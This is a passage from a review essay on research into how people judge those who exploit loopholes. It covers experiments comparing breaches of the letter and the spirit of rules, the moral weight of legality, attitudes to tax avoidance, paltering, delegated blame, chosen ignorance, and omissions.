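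Parece and colleagues also decided for themselves which stories were moral. They acknowledge that participants may have disagreed, and that moral seriousness is probably a matter of degree. They propose having one group rate how serious a moral violation each situation involves and a second group judge the loopholes. They expect judgments to get steadily harsher as the violations become more serious. If participants found some of the neutral stories slightly immoral, for example because ignoring a housemate is inconsiderate, the two sets differed less than their labels imply, and a cleaner division might have shown a larger effect.

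The moral stories probably shouldn't be averaged together. With twelve stories across five kinds of wrong, each kind has only two or three, too few to compare the kinds, and Parece and colleagues didn't try to. Kupfer and colleagues review evidence that people give different weight to an actor's state of mind when judging harm, purity and loyalty violations. If some leniency towards loopholes comes from doubt about what the actor understood, it should vary between these areas too. People might make some allowance for a person who causes harm through a convenient reading of an instruction but none for one who desecrates something in the same way, or the reverse. An average of 95% of the way to refusal could describe all five kinds fairly well, or it could combine no leniency for some with ordinary leniency for others.

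Parece and colleagues suggest that whether someone accepts a loophole in a religious rule may also depend on how much they care about sanctity. They caution against assuming that those who care most will tolerate loopholes least. They cite the Hasidim and the Misnagdim, rival movements in Eastern European Judaism that both considered themselves devout but disagreed about whether reading scripture legalistically was legitimate.

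## Experiments on the letter and the spirit of the law

A housemate who makes a request can explain what it was for, but a written rule has to work without that help. It applies to people its authors never met, and someone else usually enforces it. Researchers were already running experiments on such rules before the first loophole studies appeared in 2021. In several of these experiments, participants judged separately whether the actor broke the rule and what penalty the actor should get, so we can see where the two judgments differ.

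Suppose John hangs a "no shoes" sign on his front door to keep his floors clean. A visitor in muddy boots breaks both the letter and the spirit of his rule, which is equivalent to open refusal. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks only the letter, and a visitor with muddy bare feet breaks only the spirit. The barefoot visitor is exploiting a loophole if they took their boots off to get around the sign. Otherwise, the sign just doesn't cover their case.

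Suppose a rule bans shoes in the house to keep the floor clean. Walking in with muddy bare feet breaks only the spirit of the rule, wearing muddy boots breaks both the letter and the spirit, and wearing clean new shoes breaks only the letter. To measure leniency toward loopholes, an experiment has to compare the muddy feet with the muddy boots. Many of the experiments instead compare the muddy feet with the new shoes, which shows only whether people care more about the letter or the spirit.

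### A disabled parking space

Garcia and colleagues suggest that lawmakers write the letter of a law around what officers can check, and that this may leave a loophole. They based one of their experiments on a law that lets anyone whose car has a disabled licence plate use a disabled parking space. The law's stated intention is to give disabled people accessible parking, but officers can't examine every driver, so they check the plate, which is easy to see.

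Sixty adults imagined parking at a university in a space reserved for cars with disability plates. Half read that they had a plate but weren't disabled, so they broke only the spirit of the law. The other half read that they were disabled but were driving a friend's car, which had no plate, so they broke only the letter. Everyone answered three yes-or-no questions.

| Participants who said yes | Broke only the spirit | Broke only the letter |
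|---|---|---|
| The act was illegal | 23% | 83% |
| The act violated the law's intention | 80% | 37% |
| I should get a ticket | 33% | 57% |

The table in the published article mislabels the spirit-only column as "Breaking Letter And Spirit", though the text makes clear that this condition involved no violation of the letter. Anyone who relied on the table alone would wrongly conclude that two thirds of people would let off a driver who broke both the letter and the spirit of the law.

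The percentages correspond to 30 people in each group. Of the 30 who broke only the spirit of the law, 24 said they had violated its intention and 10 said they should get a ticket. So at least 14 people thought they had violated the law's intention but shouldn't be ticketed. Only 7 called the act illegal, so at least 3 of the 10 thought they should get a ticket for something they considered legal.

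Garcia and colleagues emphasise the 33%, because under the law as written, nobody in that group would get a ticket. They conclude that people can be culpable without breaking the letter of a law. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why most of the people who saw a violation still wanted no penalty.

Part of the explanation may be that a ticket is a legal penalty, and people think an officer needs legal grounds to issue one. A driver could feel ashamed of taking the space and still answer no to the ticket question. Garcia and colleagues used that question to measure culpability, or how much people deserve blame, so they would have recorded this driver as not culpable. The 33% therefore probably underestimates how many people blamed themselves. Participants may also have thought they did little harm, since the story doesn't mention a disabled driver who needed the space.

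Participants may also have gone easy on themselves, because the driver in the story was "you". Garcia and colleagues tested this in a different experiment, where 122 adults judged either themselves or somebody else for speeding, leaving a $500 fee off a tax return, or catching eight fish when the limit was six. The more participants thought an act violated the law's intention, the more they favoured a ticket, and it made no significant difference whose act it was. But all three acts broke the letter of the law, so people might still be lenient with themselves when the wording gives them an excuse.

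With 30 people in each group, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval around the 33% is about 19% to 51%. The gap in tickets between the two groups had a p-value of 0.06 on a one-tailed test, or about 0.12 on the more usual two-tailed test, and the true gap could be anything from roughly zero to nearly 50 points. The experiment gives good evidence that people distinguish the legality of an act from its fit with the law's purpose, but only weak evidence that they would rather ticket the disabled driver without a plate than the able-bodied driver with one.

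It also had no group that broke both the letter and the spirit, so it can't measure leniency. In the research group's other experiments, 88% of people who imagined driving at 87 miles per hour in a 55 zone thought they should get a ticket, as did 97% of people who had parked across the line into someone else's space. Both figures are far above the 33% for the driver with the plate, which suggests considerable leniency, but the offences are too different for the size of the gap to mean much.

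Garcia and colleagues also studied a real and much graver case in which the actor may have kept to the letter of the law. A homeowner in Georgia shot and killed Ronald Westbrook, a 72-year-old with Alzheimer's disease who had wandered from home and knocked on the door. The local sheriff said that the state's stand-your-ground law might cover the shooting. Participants watched a news report, and those who thought the homeowner had violated the law's intention found him more culpable (a correlation of 0.60). This held after controlling for six other ratings, including how serious the act was and how responsible the victim was. But the analysis covered only 40 people, and anyone who already blamed the homeowner had a reason to say that lawmakers never meant to protect him. The homeowner also doesn't seem to have been exploiting the law when he fired.

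### Three ways to park at a museum

In *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment* (Bregant, 2018), 161 adults read about Springdale, a city where parents of small children had trouble parking at a popular science museum. The city reserved some wide spaces near the entrance for residents who had limited mobility, were pregnant or had small children, and set a fine of up to $200 for anyone else who used them.

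Each participant then read one of three stories about Susan Smith, who parks in a reserved space on a busy day. In the first, Susan lives two hours away, has come alone and could easily walk from a more distant space, so she breaks both the letter and the spirit of the ordinance. In the second, she also lives two hours away but has a toddler, a baby and a stroller with her. She breaks the letter because she isn't a resident, but she needs the kind of help the city wanted to give. In the third, Susan is a resident who has recently become pregnant, has no symptoms and could easily walk. She follows the letter of the ordinance but doesn't need the space.

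| | Broke both | Broke only the letter | Broke only the spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan violated the ordinance (0 to 6) | 5.13 | 3.95 | 2.49 |
| Average fine | $116 | $60 | $49 |
| Participants who chose no fine | 5% | 36% | 43% |
| Susan intended to violate the ordinance (0 to 6) | 3.95 | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| Susan's actions were harmful (0 to 6) | 3.33 | 1.82 | 2.10 |

(The dissertation gives the top of the rating scale as 7, but its statistical tests use a midpoint of 3, so the scale must have run from 0 to 6.)

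Participants fined the pregnant Susan 42% as much as the Susan who broke both the letter and the spirit of the law. If a driver who complied would pay nothing, keeping to the letter spared her more than half of the penalty. Omar's loophole spared him only about a fifth of the expected trouble. Fines and expected trouble aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to have been much more generous to Susan than to Omar.

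Much of that generosity may come from the story, because Susan is a doubtful example of a loophole. The ordinance explicitly includes pregnant residents, however they feel, so many participants may have thought the city wanted her to have the space. Bregant didn't ask them whether Susan had violated the ordinance's purpose. Participants tended to disagree that she intended to violate the ordinance, but this is hard to interpret because someone who exploits a loophole doesn't intend to violate the rule either.

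The harm ratings are more surprising. The pregnant resident and the lone visitor from out of town both take a convenient space that they don't need on a crowded day, yet participants rated the visitor's act 1.23 points more harmful. Some may have given weight to the pregnancy. But Bregant also suggests that adults can see breaking a rule as a harm in itself, because rules preserve order. If so, giving two stories the same practical consequences doesn't rule out harm as an explanation for leniency, because participants may still see more harm in the story where somebody breaks the rule.

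As in the university case, participants' judgments of whether someone had broken the rule did not match the penalties they chose. They were much surer that the mother with the stroller had violated the ordinance than that the pregnant resident had, by about a point and a half. Yet they fined the two women similar amounts, and the $11 difference could easily be due to chance. Bregant points out a flaw in this comparison. The complaints about parking had come from residents, so participants could reasonably have thought that the ordinance was partly meant to help residents, in which case the mother also violated its spirit to some degree.

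Many participants seem to have treated the fine as a yes-or-no decision. Almost everybody fined the woman who broke both the letter and the spirit of the law, while 43% chose not to fine the pregnant resident. Those who fined the resident charged her $86 on average, compared with $122 for the woman who broke both. Waived fines account for between 50% and 70% of the gap in average fines, depending on the method of calculation, and smaller fines account for the rest.

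### Did she break the rule?

The group that studied the restaurant's ban on dogs also looked at other rules, including the ban on shoes. Across four rules, their 200 volunteers said that an actor had violated the rule about 62% of the time when the actor broke only its letter, and 22% of the time when the actor broke only its spirit. So most people would say that the visitor with muddy bare feet hadn't broken John's rule, even though the floor is now filthy.

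Hannikainen and colleagues found the same preference for the letter in their survey across 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of their scenarios, in which a law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used a mouthwash containing alcohol breaks only the letter of this law, while one who has taken ecstasy breaks only its spirit. Both the wording and the purpose affected people's verdicts, whatever their nationality.

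The extra weight people gave to the wording varied markedly between countries. Hannikainen and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in how much people's moral opinions influenced their judgments. In some countries, people who thought the driver on ecstasy had done something wrong were considerably more likely to say that he had broken the alcohol law, while in others this opinion made less difference. The loophole ratings come almost entirely from Americans, so they may not apply elsewhere. People who exploit loopholes should find it harder to claim that they broke no rule in places where moral disapproval counts for more in deciding what a rule covers.

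Lawyers relied on the letter of the law more than laypeople did. They were more inclined to set aside their moral judgment of the act altogether, so a lawyer might think that the driver on ecstasy was reckless and deserved to lose his licence, and still say that he hadn't violated this particular law. Legal training seems to make people separate more sharply whether someone broke a rule from whether he is to blame, but that doesn't mean lawyers think better of people who exploit loopholes.

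Hannikainen and colleagues also tested why people would prefer the letter of a law to its spirit. Two players had to judge cases without communicating, and an incentive to give matching answers made them stick more closely to the literal meaning. The total of 5,794 participants covers both this game and the survey. Two people with different values are most likely to agree on a law's wording. If you don't know whether a stranger cares more about road safety or personal freedom, you can't easily guess what they will think the law is for, but you can be fairly confident that you both know ecstasy isn't alcohol.

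The same uncertainty may partly explain why participants expect people who use loopholes to be treated leniently, if they condemn a loophole themselves but aren't sure that others will. This is probably a minor factor in the household stories, where the speaker knows exactly what the request meant. It could matter more for a law, because the officials and juries who apply it disagree about its purpose.

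The preference for the letter also depends on what else participants are asked. In the restaurant survey, and again with the four rules, participants assessed the wording and the purpose as well as giving a verdict. A later experiment with 364 people varied the additional questions, and the preference disappeared among participants who were not asked about blame. On a scale from 1 to 7, they agreed about equally that a rule had been violated when the actor broke only the letter (3.46) and only the spirit (3.54). Among participants who also judged whether the actor was morally blameworthy, the ratings were 4.58 for breaking the letter and 3.45 for breaking the spirit.

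The researchers' explanation is that people use a question about rule-breaking to express disapproval if they have no other way to do it. When they can assign blame separately, they can answer the rule question according to the rule's wording. This explanation is plausible, but the results fit only half of it. It implies that people who could blame the visitor with muddy feet separately would be less willing to say he had broken the rule, but their ratings barely changed. The whole change came from people being more willing to say that visitors in new shoes had broken it. So adding a question about blame may have little effect on how people judge a loophole, but a large effect on how that judgment compares with their judgment of a technical breach.

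In another of their experiments, separate groups of people judged the same 24 borderline cases. One group judged whether the actor had broken the rule, another whether the act fitted the rule's words, and a third whether the actor was to blame. People tended to say the rule was broken more often in cases where the act fitted the words better, and in cases where the actor got more blame. But fit with the words correlated only weakly with blame (0.28), and the correlation wasn't statistically significant. So knowing that an act falls outside a rule's wording tells you rather little about whether people will blame the person who did it, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation.

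### Good rules, bad rules and second thoughts

Courts sometimes depart from the wording too. In 2019 the High Court of Ireland ruled against Roderick Jones, an Australian applying for citizenship. The law required a year of "continuous residence", which the court took to mean he couldn't leave the country even for a day. The Court of Appeal called that reading overly literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel. It didn't make clear whether it was following what the lawmakers had intended or what seemed reasonable. Experiments with sensible rules can't separate these two explanations, because people also approve of what a sensible rule is intended to do.

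In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) invented rules with bad purposes. In one story, a nuclear power plant admits only trained personnel to its control room. Some participants read that the rule is meant to prevent accidents, while others read that it protects the secrecy of an inhumane research programme on radiation. In the second version, a human rights activist completes the training and enters the control room. This is a clear case of exploiting a loophole, because she follows the rule exactly in order to defeat its purpose.

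In this experiment, 127 students in an introductory law course in Ireland rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person had violated the rule. Their ratings rose by 2.02 points when the person's action defeated a good purpose, but by a statistically insignificant 0.35 points when it defeated a bad one. People who care about the spirit of a rule therefore seem to blame someone for using a loophole mainly when they approve of the purpose it defeats, rather than simply deferring to whoever wrote the rule.

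The students' own disapproval of the actor statistically accounted for this difference between good and bad purposes, which fits the idea that moral judgment comes first and shapes the verdict on the rule. But the students rated the actors' conduct only after giving all their verdicts, so some may have adjusted their moral opinions to match. Whether the actor had broken the rule's wording still explained far more of the variation in verdicts than whether the actor had defeated its purpose.

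Flanagan and colleagues ran six experiments with 2,473 participants, most of them online workers. Whether participants thought someone had broken a rule also depended on what that person knew and on how blameworthy they were for reasons outside the rule. If two people used the same loophole in the same way, observers would therefore be more likely to say that the one they already disliked had broken the rule.

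In two of the experiments, Flanagan and colleagues made some participants answer under time pressure and others wait before answering. Verdicts that went against the rule's wording were more common under pressure than after a delay. In a loophole case, such a verdict means that the person *did* break the rule. So hurried people should be harsher on the visitor with muddy feet, and more forgiving of the one in new shoes, than people who have had time to think. Flanagan and colleagues mention police work as a setting where people have to apply rules quickly, so their moral values may affect the outcome more.

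People relied more on the wording after a delay, which makes it less likely that they are lenient towards loopholes simply because they haven't thought about them. But this result only concerns whether people thought the actor broke the rule. After a pause, someone might decide that the visitor with muddy feet technically did nothing forbidden and still be as annoyed with him as before, or more so.

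Instructions can also push people towards the letter of the law. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz studied 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy for one side of a case swayed their decisions. It swayed them less when they were instructed to follow the plain meaning of the law than when they focused on what the legislature intended. Plain-meaning instructions therefore give unlikeable people a fairer hearing, but they also protect those who chose their conduct to fit the wording.

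### Is it worse because it's illegal?

Keeping to the letter of the law might also affect blame directly. In 2026, Kara-Yakoubian, Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker published four experiments on this in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with 1,053 participants in Canada. Participants read ten short stories set in invented countries, about acts such as burning a flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping cart. The stories described an act as illegal for some judgments and "not illegal" for others. People rated the same act as more morally wrong when it was illegal, and they thought less of the person who did it. A preprint, *Between Law and Conscience*, had the same main result in three experiments with 1,226 participants.

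Suppose two drivers take parking spaces they don't need. They cause the same inconvenience, and both know what the spaces are for, but only one breaks the ordinance. If illegality makes an act seem worse, people will blame the driver who kept to the letter of the ordinance less, even if the cases are otherwise equal and nobody finds the loophole funny. This holds whether people add blame for an illegal act or subtract it for a legal one.

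Participants rated illegal acts more harshly than legal ones even when they knew that the person had broken the law unintentionally, which suggests that people don't condemn lawbreakers only for their defiance. Deliberate lawbreaking still got the harshest ratings. Illegal acts also got harsher ratings when the laws came from a totalitarian government in which citizens had no say. People seem to use the law as a shortcut for working out what is wrong, even when they have little reason to respect the lawmaker.

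Other researchers found that legal permission can improve people's opinion of dubious behaviour. In *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches*, people judged conduct more moral when a legislature or court permitted it than when one prohibited it, apparently because the law changed their sense of what others accept. In the four studies reported in *Law and moral order*, people found the same questionable conduct more permissible if the authorities had closed the case or a court had cleared the person than if there had been an indictment or a conviction. Closing the case without charges had about the same effect as clearing the person. This could help people who exploit loopholes, because prosecutors will often not charge someone who kept to the letter of the law, and the public may take the lack of charges as a sign that the person did nothing very wrong.

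Legality may not have a large effect on how people judge the loopholes they most resent. In the fourth of Kara-Yakoubian's experiments, some participants also read whether local residents found the behaviour acceptable. Legality had the most influence when the law and local opinion agreed, and its effect was no longer statistically significant when they conflicted. The two conflict over a widely hated form of tax avoidance, for example, because the law allows it but most people disapprove. Legality might then do little to protect the person who uses the loophole. This would fit the finding that people are less lenient towards loopholes in moral contexts.

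Exploiting a loophole is also less clearly legal than an act labelled "not illegal". Seven of the 30 people who parked with a valid plate at the university called their own act illegal, although the law plainly allowed it. People who think this way won't give the driver credit for keeping to the letter of the law, because they think the driver broke it.

Legality had a larger effect in three of the four experiments among people who regard respect for authority as a moral virtue. If legality does contribute to leniency, the people who care most about obeying the law should show a wider gap between their judgments of a loophole and of open refusal. They would judge the lone visitor who ignores Springdale's sign especially harshly, and would give more weight to the other visitors' compliance with its wording. None of the parking experiments measured participants' respect for authority, so this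 prediction remains untested.

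## Tax avoidance, misleading truths and chosen ignorance

From 1766, England charged its window tax only on houses with seven or more windows. Over the following years, houses with exactly seven windows became a third as common across England and Wales, and bricked-up windows are still a familiar sight. Owners who bricked up windows kept to the letter of the tax but defeated its purpose, which was to charge people according to the size of their property. Onu, Oats and colleagues (2019) describe this case in *Gaming the System*, a study of how small businesses approach tax.

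Tax is a good subject for studying leniency because the stakes are real and avoidance, which is legal, can be compared with evasion, which is illegal. The state can lose the same amount either way. Economists and psychologists have also studied people who mislead others with true statements, get someone else to do something harmful for them, or deliberately avoid learning what harm they are doing. Not all of these are loopholes, but each gives the actor a possible defence. In some of the experiments, the people judging the actors had to give up money to punish them.

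### Avoidance, flight and evasion

In *Everyday representations of tax avoidance, tax evasion, and tax flight*, Kirchler, Maciejovsky and Schneider (2003) surveyed 252 tax officers, business students, business lawyers and small business owners in Austria. Each participant read about a person who cut their taxes legally (avoidance), illegally (evasion), or by moving a business abroad purely to save tax (flight). The stories didn't use these labels. Participants wrote down whatever came to mind. Responses to avoidance included "legal", "clever" and "good idea", while responses to evasion included "illegal" and "fraud". Participants then rated how fair all three practices were, from 1 to 9. Avoidance averaged 8.17, flight 6.34 and evasion 2.92.

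Nobody rated the fairness of paying in full, but it couldn't have scored above 9. In fairness, avoidance therefore lies at most 14% of the way from compliance to evasion. The loopholes in the neutral stories, including Omar's, lay 79% of the way from compliance to refusal.

Much of what people call tax avoidance doesn't exploit a loophole, so this result may overstate how lenient they are towards loopholes. Kirchler and colleagues' participants associated avoidance with tax allowances as well as with loopholes, and someone who claims an allowance created for them is doing what the legislature wanted. Tax flight is closer to exploiting a loophole. Kirchler and colleagues describe it as keeping to the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it, and participants associated it with being legal but immoral. It lies up to 44% of the way to evasion.

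British business owners seem to make the same distinction. Onu and colleagues asked 330 owners of very small firms how likely they would be to use various ways of paying less tax. The answers fell into three groups: planning (finding savings that most people regard as legitimate), avoidance (such as routing clients' payments through an offshore company) and evasion (such as hiding income). Owners who said they complied with tax law were just as willing as others to plan (a correlation of 0.06), somewhat less willing to avoid (−0.30) and much less willing to evade (−0.68). The questions were about the owners' own taxes, so the answers don't measure blame. But in these results, using loopholes falls between obeying the law and breaking it, and planning seems to belong with obeying it.

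*Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) reports a newer American survey that covers a wider range of schemes. In it, 600 homeowners rated the acceptability of nine legal and three illegal ways to cut a tax bill, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 3 (completely acceptable). The illegal ones averaged between 0.6 and 1.0. The legal ones ranged from 1.3 for profit shifting, in which a company books its profits in a low-tax country, to 2.4 for buying different products to avoid a consumption tax. The percentages in the table show where some of these practices fall between compliance and evasion. They are upper limits, because they are calculated as if paying in full had got the top rating. For the American survey, they use 0.8 as the rating for evasion.

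| Practice | Average rating | Position between compliance (0%) and evasion (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal avoidance, Austria | 8.17 out of 9 | 14% |
| Tax flight, Austria | 6.34 out of 9 | 44% |
| Buying different products, US | 2.4 out of 3 | 27% |
| Appealing a property tax valuation, US | 2.3 out of 3 | 32% |
| Profit shifting, US | 1.3 out of 3 | 77% |

Profit shifting scored almost exactly the same as Omar did. Americans also gave low ratings, of 1.3 to 1.4, to two schemes associated with the very rich. One is carried interest, a tax break for investment fund managers. The other is "buy, borrow, die", in which people live on loans against their assets so that they never have to sell them and pay tax on the gain. So people are very forgiving of ordinary ways of saving tax, but much less forgiving of artificial ones. Averages for "tax avoidance" combine the two, which probably makes people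 look more lenient towards loopholes than they are.

People may also just dislike the corporations and billionaires who use these schemes. To check this, Holz and colleagues asked how acceptable each practice was for a household in the richest 1% and for one in the poorest 1%. Appealing a property tax bill averaged 1.86 for the rich household and 2.51 for the poor one. Ratings for evasion were also lower for the rich household by a similar amount, so people judged avoidance more leniently than evasion by about the same margin for both households.

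Opinion polls can give a very different impression. The Independent reported a YouGov survey in which 59% of people called legal tax avoidance unacceptable and only 32% called it reasonable, even though the pollsters were careful to distinguish it from evasion. The poll and the ratings conflict less than they seem to, because someone can find both practices unacceptable and still think one is far worse. A question with two answers can't measure that difference.

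Admiration may explain part of the difference. Kołodziej (2024), in *Smart if Honest*, asked 223 Polish taxpayers how smart various people were to cut their taxes as they did. Respondents rated legal methods as smarter than illegal ones. The gap was small when the actor was an employee, whose legal method was giving to charity, and much larger when the actor was an entrepreneur who moved his investments to a company in a country with lower taxes. (The published effect sizes are too large to fit the test statistics, which imply about 0.15 and 0.52 standard deviations.) The employee was using a deduction as intended, while the entrepreneur's method was closer to a loophole, and staying legal counted more in his favour. But people can consider someone smart without considering them blameless. Kołodziej cites earlier research in which people considered tax evaders more intelligent than honest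 taxpayers.

### Paying to interfere, and being tempted

Ratings cost people nothing, so Holz and colleagues also tested whether people would give up money to block someone else's legal tax saving. They told 3,681 homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, that the researchers might help a randomly chosen household appeal its property tax. Respondents could allow or block this help, and could give up a bonus of up to $30 to get the outcome they chose. About a third gave up the full $30 to stop a household in the richest 1% from getting help, compared with 4% for a household in the poorest 1%.

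The sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers carried out the choices of only one respondent in a hundred, so giving up $30 cost at most 30 cents on average. Appealing a valuation is also a poor example of a loophole, since the county provides the procedure for that purpose. Respondents could not pay to block tax evasion, so we can't tell whether they would have paid more to stop something illegal.

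Two other experiments with real money studied the people avoiding tax. In *Does Legality Matter?* (a 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2016), Blaufus, Braune and colleagues paid German students to type up test sheets and taxed their earnings. Students could leave up to six sheets off their taxable income. The instructions called this a "legal tax loophole" for half of them and "illegal tax evasion" for the other half, but the financial incentives were the same for both groups.

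| Experiment | Students | Sheets left off, "loophole" | Sheets left off, "evasion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of detection | 64 | 5.34 | 2.50 |
| 25% chance of having to repay 1.5 times the tax saved | 65 | 3.44 | 3.45 |
| Same risk, after a moral exercise | 62 | 4.06 | 2.81 |

When students couldn't get caught, those with the loophole used nearly all of it, while almost half of those given the chance to evade didn't evade at all. The difference disappeared once there was a risk of losing money, but came back when students first had to summarise what several versions of the Golden Rule had in common.

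In that third experiment, the moral exercise apparently made students who were about to evade tax more reluctant to do so, while those with the loophole left off slightly more sheets than the students in the second experiment. That increase could easily be chance, since the experiments used different students. Still, nothing indicates that thinking about how to treat other people made anyone reluctant to use a loophole. Blaufus and colleagues measured what people did, not how others judged them, but the results suggest that people can easily excuse their own behavior by telling themselves it is legal.

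Tsikas (2021) found that people act as though legal tax avoidance is wrong only after they hear that it is. In *Bringing tax avoiders to light*, 300 students played a game in groups of five. In the tax versions, each had an income of 100 units, owed 40 in tax and could legally pay less. Each group's tax payments were multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among its members. By paying nothing instead of 40, a student gained 28 units and each of the other four lost 12.

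Students paid no more when the instructions described the game in tax terms than when they used neutral terms. They paid more after reading a short newspaper-style commentary on whether legal tax avoidance could ever be legitimate, but the effect soon wore off. Showing the group photographs of everyone who had paid less than the full amount worked better, and combining the two worked best. The students evidently expected the others to think badly of them. But the computer displayed the photographs automatically, so nobody chose to shame anyone, and the game had no illegal option to compare with avoidance.

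### Misleading with true statements

Researchers use the word "paltering" for deceiving someone with true statements. Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) quotes the behavioural scientist Todd Rogers, who defines it as saying truthful things while knowingly leading the listener to a false conclusion. For example, suppose a seller knows that his used car failed to start twice last month. When a buyer asks whether it starts reliably, he says that it started first time this morning, in the frost. His answer is true, but it leads the buyer to think the car is reliable and buy it.

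Paltering closely resembles exploiting a loophole. The rule against lying is meant to stop people from deceiving each other. A palterer follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose, knowing full well what the listener wants. An outright lie would be the equivalent of open refusal, although the comparison is imperfect because a liar hides what he is doing, while Omar's defiance is in plain view.

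*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, on paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Many negotiators would rather palter than lie. According to Time, the studies involved more than 1,750 participants, and over half of a group of business executives admitted to paltering.

When describing the same statement, palterers focused on whether their words were true, while the people they misled focused on the false impression. Some of the studies suggest that palterers feel less deceptive than liars do. The people they misled thought paltering was especially unethical in response to a direct question, which fits the comparison with loopholes fairly well. If the seller volunteers a remark about the frost, he has misled you, but you hadn't asked him for anything. If you ask whether the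 car starts reliably, you tell him exactly what you need to know, and he uses your question to mislead you.

In the negotiations, paltering got people better deals than honesty did, but it also made the talks more likely to fail and the palterer's reputation more likely to suffer. A buyer who walks away from a worthwhile deal because the seller misled him is punishing the seller at his own expense, much like someone who rejects a bad offer in the Ultimatum Game. These comparisons are only with honest negotiators, so they show that victims punish paltering more than honesty, but not whether they punish it less than lying.

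Another question is whether victims punish paltering less than lying. Outside observers apparently often judge a palterer less harshly than a liar but more harshly than an honest person. Victims have less reason to care about the difference, since the buyer ends up with the same bad car either way. Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone is really better than lying to them.

Another reason for caution is that Francesca Gino co-authored the paper. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is part of a project in which her collaborators record who handled the data for each joint paper. Being listed there doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the paper. But the evidence for the contrast between speakers and victims would be stronger if an unconnected group had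 repeated the experiments.

### Delegation and chosen ignorance

In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) had students play in groups of four. One player could split the money fairly, with 5 points each, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the other two. He could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the two potential losers could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

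If the first player chose the unfair split himself, the losers punished mainly him. If he delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, they punished mainly the second player. Delegating therefore benefited the first player, even though anyone could guess that the second player, who stood to gain 4 extra points, would probably choose the unfair split. The victims were spending their own money to punish, so leniency towards indirect wrongdoing isn't limited to opinions on questionnaires.

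Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility based on how much a player's action made the unfair outcome more likely. Choosing that outcome yourself makes it certain, while delegating leaves some chance that the other person will be fair. On this measure, someone who delegates really has done a little less to bring about the harm, so the victims weren't being fooled.

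That defence fails in a later experiment, reported in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman, 2013). The second player could choose only between two unfair splits, so the first player guaranteed an unfair result by delegating. Victims still punished him less than if he had chosen it directly, and they punished the intermediary, who couldn't have given them a fair split. This is closer to a loophole, because the first player is certain to get what he wants and can still say that someone else decided.

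Bystanders do something similar. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Lucas Coffman (2011) let a third party punish a player who kept money from a poorer one. Third parties punished the player less when the money passed through an intermediary, even a completely passive one, and even though the poorer player ended up with less as a result.

Delegation differs from a loophole, however, because there is a second person to blame, so victims can punish the delegator lightly and still punish somebody. Omar bounced the ball himself, and if his housemate lets him off, nobody is punished.

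In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) studied chosen ignorance with a game in which one player divides money and can decide not to find out how his choice will affect the other person. A third party then sees what he did and what came of it, and can punish him. Third parties punished a player less if he caused an unfair result after choosing not to find out the effect than if he caused it knowingly.

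The milder penalty may be reasonable. Suppose the option that pays you best hurts the other person half the time. If you choose it without looking, you take a 50% risk of hurting them. If you look, see that it will hurt them and choose it anyway, you hurt them for certain and show that you are willing to do so knowingly. Someone who doesn't look might have spared the other person if he had. Chosen ignorance is therefore less like a loophole than paltering is, because Omar knows what his housemate wants. It resembles a loophole mainly because the actor can truthfully say that he never knowingly harmed anyone.

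### Omissions and side effects

People also judge someone less harshly for allowing a wrong than for committing it. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) tested this in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* with 151 students and twelve offences, including theft, littering, cheating in an exam and burning a flag. In one version of each offence the person committed it, and in the other they knowingly let it happen. Students rated how wrong the offence was from 0 to 100 and chose a prison sentence.

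| Offence | Wrongness, act | Wrongness, omission | Months in prison, act | Months in prison, omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of $20 | 9.95 | 5.03 | 2.18 | 0.26 |
| Injury | 19.96 | 11.81 | 7.28 | 1.19 |
| Flag-burning | 11.60 | 6.90 | 1.91 | 0.55 |
| Euthanasia | 17.54 | 12.55 | 15.03 | 10.03 |

Students were more lenient towards omissions when setting the penalty than when judging the wrong. They rated omissions 51% to 84% as wrong as acts, depending on the offence, but gave them only 1% to 67% of the prison time. The fines for Susan in Springdale showed a similar pattern, and many people declined to fine her at all. The prison percentages aren't very reliable, because sentences varied enormously between students and a few severe ones can shift the average a lot.

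The leniency was also larger for students who judged the omission first. Among those who judged the act first, it was not significant for four of the offences. Perhaps people who have already decided how bad a theft is find it harder to judge a passive version differently.

In two further experiments, DeScioli and colleagues compared harm used as a means with harm foreseen as a side effect. For example, Tina takes heroin pills to relieve a backache. Tracy wants aspirin for hers, but her two aspirins have got mixed up with two identical-looking heroin pills, so she takes all four. In the larger experiment, run online, people rated the side effect as significantly less wrong for eight of the twelve offences. When they had to choose which was morally worse, a majority (58% to 92%) picked the means for all twelve.

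The choices and ratings sometimes differed sharply. For paying for sex, the average ratings were almost identical (20.65 for the means and 20.84 for the side effect), yet 80% of people chose the means as worse. Moral loopholes also produced a small gap in the ratings and a clear majority in the choices, so the mismatch isn't specific to the loophole stories. In both sets of stories, though, people couldn't answer "equally wrong".

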